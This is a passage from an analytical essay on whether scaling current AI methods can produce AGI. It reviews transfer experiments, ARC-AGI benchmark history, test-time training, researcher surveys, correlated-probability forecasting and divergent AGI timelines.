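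### What a correlation of 0.7 would mean

Because shared data and shared ancestry distort comparisons between models, Bakshi asks for different model families to be tested within a single year. This reduces the effect of release date, but companies still differ in compute and train their models on some of the same text. If overall scale explained 70% of the variation on both a grounding test and a causal test, the scores would have a correlation of 0.7 even without any transfer between the two abilities.

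A low correlation would be just as hard to interpret. The best models now score above 90% on CLadder, the causal reasoning test Bakshi suggests. When every model scores near the maximum, small chance differences determine their ranking, and the correlation can disappear even if all of them have improved on both abilities.

There are also only ten families, so an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

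To test grounding, Bakshi suggests two collections of questions about photographs, but elsewhere in the preprint argues that matching words to images does not ground a model's symbols. A critic who accepts that argument could dismiss any result on prediction 1.

Prediction 2, by contrast, is too easy to refute. Given Epoch AI's figures, all three of its correlations should be fairly high, and with ten comparisons the confidence intervals would be so wide that they would nearly always overlap. Its measures are also loose. Bakshi would measure cultural transmission by how well a model generalizes from a few examples in a new domain, which has little to do with taking part in a culture passed from one generation to the next.

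### Training on one subject at a time

Researchers can distinguish transfer from shared growth by training a model further on a single subject and measuring how its scores on other subjects change.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, did this for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the kind of training behind most reasoning models. They compared 18 open models that other developers had trained this way with each model's earlier version, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

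Results varied widely around these averages. One model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same series gained about 25 points both in its own subject and elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models did worse even in the subject they had trained on, so the developers' training methods varied in quality.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version, training three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model under identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from one area. The copy trained on mathematics improved by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points elsewhere. The loss came from the knowledge-intensive subjects, while its programming improved. The copy trained on those subjects got worse at them but improved at mathematics.

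They concluded that gains carry over when two tasks require similar reasoning, as mathematics and programming do, and otherwise tend to disappear. The conclusion held with a second training algorithm, but less clearly with a different starting model, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere.

Some of the scores look odd. Before its finance training, one model got 3.26% on a medical test whose answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", about a tenth of what guessing would get. The model must often have failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the apparent loss of medical or legal reasoning may be a loss of the ability to format answers correctly.

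Soon afterwards, Maggie Huan and colleagues reported a partly different result. Among more than 20 open reasoning models, most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved elsewhere, as Hu and colleagues would expect. But when Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well to other domains, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. The two groups' controlled experiments used models of very different sizes, which may explain the disagreement, although Hu and colleagues did not find that larger models transferred better in their own tests.

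Bakshi cites Hu and colleagues as an example of what non-reducibility predicts, but their results do not fit levels of description very well. Training on finance did not help with law or medicine, which seem no further from finance than programming is from mathematics, and training on the knowledge-intensive subjects did help with mathematics. Similarity between tasks explains more of the results. The experiments show that narrow training often has narrow effects, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code will improve all other abilities.

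### Defining a haiku and recognizing one

Bakshi's other recent example is about transfer within a single concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can nearly always recognize one, so a few questions are enough to test them. If models misunderstand in other ways, passing the same exam may be very little evidence that they understand. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognized that its own line did not rhyme.

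The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example correctly. They also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

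These are high rates for concepts the models could define. It is hard to say how high, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. This is convincing for rhymes, but less so for detecting psychological biases in 40 posts from an internet forum, where thoughtful people might well disagree.

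All of the models are now old, and results varied even among them. In one test, a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini, which reasons before answering. On another automatic test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

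If any two tasks belong to the same level of description, defining a haiku and writing one do, so a gap in performance between them cannot be evidence about levels. The study supports Bakshi's separate claim that a high score on a test made for people does not show that a machine has the ability a person would need to earn it.

### How far apart are different kinds of work?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) looks for uneven progress by putting different kinds of work on one scale, again measuring tasks by how long they take people. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models managed tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and that length was doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the tasks they managed were 40 to 100 times shorter, but the length was growing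 at a similar rate.

A 100-fold gap is between six and seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, screen-based work would be a little over two years behind software. That looks more like a delay than a barrier, though METR had to estimate many of the human times and could not know that the rates would stay the same.

By contrast, the length of trip that Tesla's self-driving software could handle was doubling only about 0.6 times a year. This fits Bakshi's view that bodily skill does not follow from progress elsewhere. But it does not test transfer, because Tesla's software is a separate system with its own training, and driving has to be far more reliable than an exam answer.

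### Can a single advance help on several levels?

Prediction 3 probably won't be refuted for a while, partly because of how Bakshi words it. To refute it, a single release would have to improve by similar proportions on simulated robot tasks and on tests such as competition mathematics, with no training for either task. Models that already score close to 100% on the mathematics have no room for a proportional gain. Web training improved Google DeepMind's robots, but that would not count because those robots also trained on recordings of robot tasks.

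Prediction 5 is more likely to fail. The most likely counterexample is the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. Models trained this way score much higher on causal questions, one bid almost perfectly in simple auctions, and small models began to question their own steps without being rewarded for it. These results involve three of Bakshi's constraints, causal reasoning, incentive compatibility and structured disagreement, which belong to more than one level.

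Bakshi could dispute each of these results, for instance because the causal test contains shortcuts. The evidence also comes from models that differed in more than this training. Finally, the prediction refers to an architectural innovation, which a training method arguably is not, although the condition for refuting the prediction requires only "a single innovation".

A laboratory could settle much of this with a fairly cheap experiment. It would take one pretrained model, give one copy the reasoning training and another an equal amount of ordinary training, and compare them on new tests of all three constraints. Nothing in the training should resemble the tests. If the first copy did clearly better on all three, it would be hard to maintain that advances at one level don't carry over to others.

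### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Bakshi uses one episode to illustrate the whole argument. In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as keeping only the largest shape, and then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average and need no special knowledge.

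AI systems did badly on the puzzles for five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020, and that the winner solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models' scores stayed below 10%. In 2024 the leading method trained a model briefly on each puzzle's examples before it answered, which raised the contest record to 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% using an enormous amount of computation per puzzle.

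The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set in March 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the new set kept the puzzle format but was meant to have fewer puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that this was necessary because most of the old puzzles took only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program could solve many by brute force. The new ones take people about 300 seconds. Reasoning models' scores fell back to between single digits and about 20%, and the winner of the 2025 contest, a specialized model with 4 billion parameters, scored 24%.

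Bakshi concludes that computation can saturate a fixed test without making a system learn more efficiently, so the same gap reappears on the next test. The figure of 24% was already a poor guide to frontier models when the preprint appeared in July 2026, because it came from a contest that restricted computing resources. The same month, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0%. Cost was no longer an obstacle on the original puzzles either, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of them at $0.52 each.

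The foundation's own explanation for these gains partly supports Bakshi. A program can generate and check millions of similar puzzles, and a model trained on enough of them has little left to work out. On Chollet's definition, all that practice counts against the model. *ARC-AGI-3* offers one clue that this happened, intentionally or not. In the puzzle files, numbers stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the right colours in its reasoning without being told which number meant which. This shows that the model had been trained on such puzzles, but not how much of its score depended on them.

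The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly, but there is no limit on how long a model can think between moves.

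Human testers could solve every game. The best AI score at release was 0.50%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software connecting a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The standard figure is the fairer comparison between companies. The difference between the two scores suggests that much of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness came from not having a good way to keep track of what it had already seen.

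| Test | Released | Frontier models at first | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | single digits | about 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | single digits to about 20% | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% (September 2026) |

Defenders of scaling will point to the last column, which shows that the first gap took five years to close, the second took 16 months, and models covered more than half of the third in six months. ARC-AGI-3 also requires models to explore without instructions and work out what to aim for, abilities that resemble curiosity and intrinsic goal formation on Bakshi's list.

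The low starting scores in the preceding column raise a fair objection. If success on one set of puzzles had reflected a general ability to learn, models should have started the next set well above zero, as people do. But the low scores are partly a result of how the tests were designed. The designers wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a new version was bound to begin with low scores. The scores show that such tasks still existed in March 2026, but they don't show that models fail at most new things.

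The resets also have little to do with levels of description. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same grids and the same kind of rule, so a boundary between sciences was not what kept success on the first from carrying over to the second. Training on generated puzzles would explain both why models start poorly and why they then improve quickly. To check whether models still improve this way, the foundation could keep the next set of games entirely private, make them unlike anything public, and test models that developers had finished training before anyone knew the format.

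## If scale is not enough, what is missing, and what follows for forecasts?

Most critics of scaling name missing abilities that are more specific than Bakshi's constraints. They tend to list learning that continues after training, learning from less data, reliable generalization, and a model of how the world works. A forecast depends partly on whether these abilities require one discovery, several, or only more of what developers already do.

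### Four abilities

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. If a lawyer corrects a model's mistake, the correction can stay in the conversation or go into a file of notes, but the model itself does not change. A trainee given the same correction would soon remember it without notes.

People also learn from far less language. A twelve-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about ten thousand times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the child also has years of sight and touch and a brain shaped by evolution.

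The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is mainly concerned with generalization. In *Breaking news*, a 2024 post, he restates a view he has held since 1998, that neural networks can generalize within the space their training examples cover but have trouble beyond it. The post discusses a preprint which found that models trained on images and text needed exponentially more data for each equal gain. For instance, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds five points to a score, adding another five requires going to 100,000. Marcus also wrote that this problem was why driverless cars were still only demos. Waymo was in fact already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco, but only in areas it had mapped in advance, and that limit is consistent with his view about generalization.

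A world model lets an agent predict the results of its actions, so it can compare plans before trying any of them. Someone carrying a full tray toward a closed door can see that she should put the tray down before opening it. LeCun wants networks to learn such models from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, rather than every pixel or word. The theorems of Richens and his colleagues support his view that a world model is needed, but they don't imply that anyone has to design one in.

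### Learning while reading

Researchers have made the most concrete progress on the first of these abilities. In test-time training, a model keeps adjusting some of its parameters during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents this as closer to human learning than the usual research on continual learning, in which a model adapts to a slowly changing stream of data. People learn from their own experience, mostly without a boundary between training and testing.

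The method needs no teacher because any text contains its own answers. According to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the most natural signal is the loss that developers already use in pretraining. The end-to-end method applies this loss to a long document in four steps:

1. The model reads a short stretch of the document and predicts each token before seeing it.
2. The program calculates the loss on that stretch.
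3. It adjusts some of the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.
4. The model reads the next stretch with the adjusted parameters.

Suppose the first page of a contract defines "the Vessel" as a particular tanker. An ordinary transformer can look back at that page at any point, which takes more computation as the document gets longer. The end-to-end method limits how far back the model can look, so anything useful from the first page has to be stored as changes to the model's parameters. Pretraining prepares the model for this by optimizing its starting parameters to predict well after such changes.

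The researchers tested models with 3 billion parameters on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Longer texts improved the new model's predictions as much as an ordinary transformer's, and at 128,000 tokens the new model ran 2.7 times as fast. But the ordinary transformer was far better at finding one specific item in a long text. The adjusted parameters seem to keep the gist of a document but lose many of the details.

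That version requires special pretraining. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing models by letting one set of weights in some layers change during use.

None of this yet matches what the trainee does. As *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains, the weights that change are specific to one sequence of text, while the rest of the model stays fixed. When the document ends, the model loses what it learned. Retaining that learning is harder, partly because networks that train on new material tend to lose old skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that found 87 papers on test-time training, describes attempts to give models a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into their lasting parameters.

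Whether current systems learn during use depends on the definition of learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) requires only that a system write down what it finds out in a form that affects its later behaviour, so a file of notes would count. Critics who insist that the parameters must change need to say what a model with good notes could not do. One plausible answer is that it could not acquire skills, since nobody learns to play the violin from written notes, however complete.

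### A new paradigm or a few additions?

LeCun and Sutton want the largest changes. In 2025 LeCun told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", and in September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path". Sutton's position is more surprising, since defenders of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models imitate what people say and have no goals in the world that they could learn from achieving or missing. He granted that they use massive computation but said they also depend on a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them.

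Marcus and Chollet would both combine neural networks with something else. Marcus has long wanted to add explicit symbols and rules. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led a large study of AI research in 2025, offers a similar idea in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article from IBM. She suggests that a language model could propose an answer and a symbolic program could check its logic. In a 2025 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Chollet proposed that a system should build a new program for each unfamiliar task, with a neural network guiding the search for that program.

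Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was beginning again. He thinks today's models generalize far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but probably has a less impressive career than one who did well after 100 hours. He wants a better principle of learning, and guessed that a system that learns as well as a person is five to twenty years away.

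Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is the closest of the six to the scaling hypothesis. In December 2025 he said that developers should push scaling to the maximum, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

Five of the six therefore think present methods leave out something important, and Hassabis thinks they probably do. This gives some support to Bakshi's view that scaling alone will fall short, but much less to the view that no single advance could be enough, since Sutton and Sutskever are each looking for one general way of learning that would produce many abilities.

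### What researchers said in a survey

Rossi's study was for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers worked on the study from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The panel also surveyed the society's wider community, and 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing AGI.

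Journalists and critics of the industry often cite the 76% figure, sometimes as the view of AI researchers in general, which the sample does not justify. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded, of whom 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably comes from well under 475 people. Those with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to answer.

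The question's wording is also ambiguous. A respondent in early 2025 might or might not have counted reinforcement learning for long reasoning as a current approach, since the first models trained that way were only months old. The question also leaves open how much else is necessary, so Hassabis and LeCun could both have answered "unlikely".

Other answers suggest what the respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered about reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons at a human level. Models have since become much better at mathematics and programming without symbolic techniques making up half of them, although many call calculators and run code. Three quarters of those who answered about embodiment agreed that it matters for the future of AI research.

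No newer survey seems to have repeated the question about scaling. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, estimated when AGI will arrive but not how.

### The profile of a model with no memory

A more systematic way to find what is missing is to test for everything that people can do. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks, Marcus and many others, attempts this with a list of abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory over a century by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The definition lists ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

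| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 7 points in reasoning and 6 in mathematics but none in storing memories. The memory tests include recalling an address or the ending of someone's draft novel from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers work around the gap by giving models very long documents to read each time, but argue that this is expensive and won't work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest adding a small module whose weights keep changing, similar to what test-time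 training researchers are building.

The total hides this gap. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that equal weights let an unimportant strength make up for a serious weakness. For example, a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on storage earns 9 of the 20 points available for the two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the ordinary average that penalizes uneven profiles, and GPT-5 scores about 24% on it. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero.

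The right calculation depends on the abilities being combined. An average suits abilities that can substitute for one another, and a product suits abilities that are all indispensable. The constraints on Bakshi's list are all indispensable, so a system that met twenty-two of the twenty-three perfectly would still not qualify.

Even a score of 100% would not satisfy every critic. Aguilera Briones observes that this definition counts a system as broad if it covers many domains, even if it cannot cope with conditions unlike those in training, which is Marcus's concern. The definition also leaves out physical skill.

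Frontier models have improved a lot since GPT-5, but by August 2026 the definition's official website had published no newer scores. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to score above 57%, with gains especially on memory, if it had software that let it work as an agent. This is an informal guess that again depends on whether notes count as memory.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* offers a useful way to turn such a profile into a forecast, by estimating how large an advance each gap requires. Some gaps need only routine engineering, some need a breakthrough like the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, and others would need a change as large as the pretrained transformer. Breakthroughs of the second kind seem to arrive every few years, so a forecaster who thinks one or two of them are missing should expect AGI much sooner than one who thinks the field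 needs to start again.

### Many tools and no master key

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single discovery will matter so much. In *Irreducible Detail*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that general theories in many fields predict their own limits. For example, a good code looks random to anyone without the key, and there are too many possible codes for any general method to break them all, so code-breakers need to know many facts about particular codes. Ecologists likewise can't deduce the species in a forest from the theory of natural selection.

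Hanson thinks intelligence is similar. On his view, brains and ordinary software are smart because they contain many powerful tools, each useful for some tasks but not all. The architecture that organizes the tools makes some difference, but usually less than having more and better tools. If most of the value comes from accumulating expensive parts, a small project is unlikely to find a theory that suddenly puts it far ahead of everyone else, and progress should be gradual and spread among many developers.

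"Irreducible" means something different here than it does for Bakshi. Hanson means detail that nobody can compress into a short theory, and such detail can occur within a single level of description. His view also does not imply that people must supply the detail. A pretrained language model's parameters contain an enormous amount of it, yet the program that trained the model is short. Hanson could therefore be right that a mind contains this much detail even if scaling is enough to produce it.

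His economic point holds up better. Acquiring detail costs money, whether a company pays engineers to write it or pays for the data and computation to learn it. The best models have come from several competing companies at great expense. His forecast would be wrong if one company found a way to acquire the remaining detail far more cheaply than its rivals.

### Multiplying the chances

A long list of requirements seems to make AGI unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the twenty-three constraints a 90% chance of being met by some date. If the constraints are statistically independent, so that success or failure on one doesn't change the odds of another, the chance of meeting them all is

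$$0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. The number of constraints matters a great deal. Without the five whose necessity Bakshi leaves open, the chance is about 15%, and with only the six main ones it is 53%.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that someone finds a general method of learning. If they do, each constraint has a 99% chance of being met, and if they don't, each has a 54% chance. The chance for any single constraint is still

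$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.90$$

but the chance of meeting them all is now

$$0.8 \times 0.99^{23} + 0.2 \times 0.54^{23} \approx 0.63$$

The forecaster is as confident in each item as before, but the forecast has risen from 9% to 63%. When each of twenty-three items has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed can be anything from 0 to 90%, depending on how the successes are related.

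Bakshi's argument is about whether the constraints are conceptually distinct, but distinct constraints may not be statistically independent. The lights in twenty-three houses are distinct, but one power cut can put them all out. A forecaster therefore also needs to know whether a common cause, such as a better learning method or more compute, would affect many constraints at once.

The two forecasters should also update differently on the same evidence. Suppose ten constraints have been met. The forecaster who assumes independence still gives the eleventh a 90% chance, while the one who thinks a general method may exist is now almost certain that it does, and gives 99%. If the first constraint tested had failed, the second forecaster would have dropped to 58% for the next one, and the first would have stayed at 90%. This is why evidence about transfer matters to forecasts.

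These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows the true chance of a general method. But forecasters should either explain why the probabilities they multiply are independent or name the common cause that links them.

### Could a scaled system find what is missing?

Defenders of scaling can reply that, even if the critics are right about current models, scaling may lead to AGI indirectly. It may produce systems that are good enough at AI research to find the missing methods. Such a system would need to propose changes to learning methods, run experiments and recognize which results matter, but it would not need a body or a place in an institution.

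Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that current models cannot do this. People choose the training data, the architecture, the task and the measure of success, and the machine only adjusts parameters. He thinks the hard part of many problems is finding a new way to see them. His example is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, where the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one would take a person far too long. But each domino covers one light and one dark square, and the missing corners were the same colour, so it can't be done. Roitblat expects models to repeat insights like this from the web but not to have new ones.

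Mathematics has since become harder for Roitblat to use as evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to decide how much insight the checkable ones contain. But a model that proves new theorems is doing more than repeating old solutions, though Roitblat's point about who chooses the problems is harder to answer.

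The laboratories report rapid progress in automating their own research. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still direct the work and set its priorities.

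Both companies judged themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Even if Anthropic's 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

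An independent test was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on rival answers to their own questions. Still, the agents did worst at the part of research that a search for missing methods depends on.

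Software development shows that speeding up one step can still leave the whole process slow. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. In AI research, the slow steps may be running large experiments, which takes scarce computing power, and deciding what to try next.

Automated research should help most where a quick test can show whether an idea works. Test-time training is a good candidate because a program can run thousands of variants and measure the loss of each. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure institutional intelligence, so automated research should help less there. If scaled systems do find missing methods, they will probably find them for some of Bakshi's constraints long before others.

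### Why forecasts differ by decades

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester also criticizes Marcus, because some of the ten requirements he has since named in a bet look more like requirements for superintelligence than for AGI.

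Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are almost as far apart:

| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder (May 2026) | An AI system builds its successor without people | about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | median 2047 |
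| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | median 2050 |

The dates in the last two rows make AGI seem closer than the experts' estimates imply. Their median estimate was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so someone who held both of their median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050.

Different definitions explain part of the spread. The institute's standard is another long list for a system to complete, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an earlier survey of AI researchers, shows how much such wording can matter. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2116. The two answers seem inconsistent, because most occupations consist of tasks.

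But definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Metaculus's definition requires some robotics and the institute's does not, yet the Metaculus date is about 18 years earlier. The institute also recruits its panel, while anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Those who choose to spend time on AGI questions there may already expect it soon. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

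The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the same advances would close most of the gaps. People who expect AI systems to speed up AI research, and one better learning method to supply most of the missing abilities, think the gaps will probably close together and expect AGI within a few years. Others may agree with them about how good today's models are but expect AGI to be decades away, because they think each gap will need its own data, experiments and years of use.
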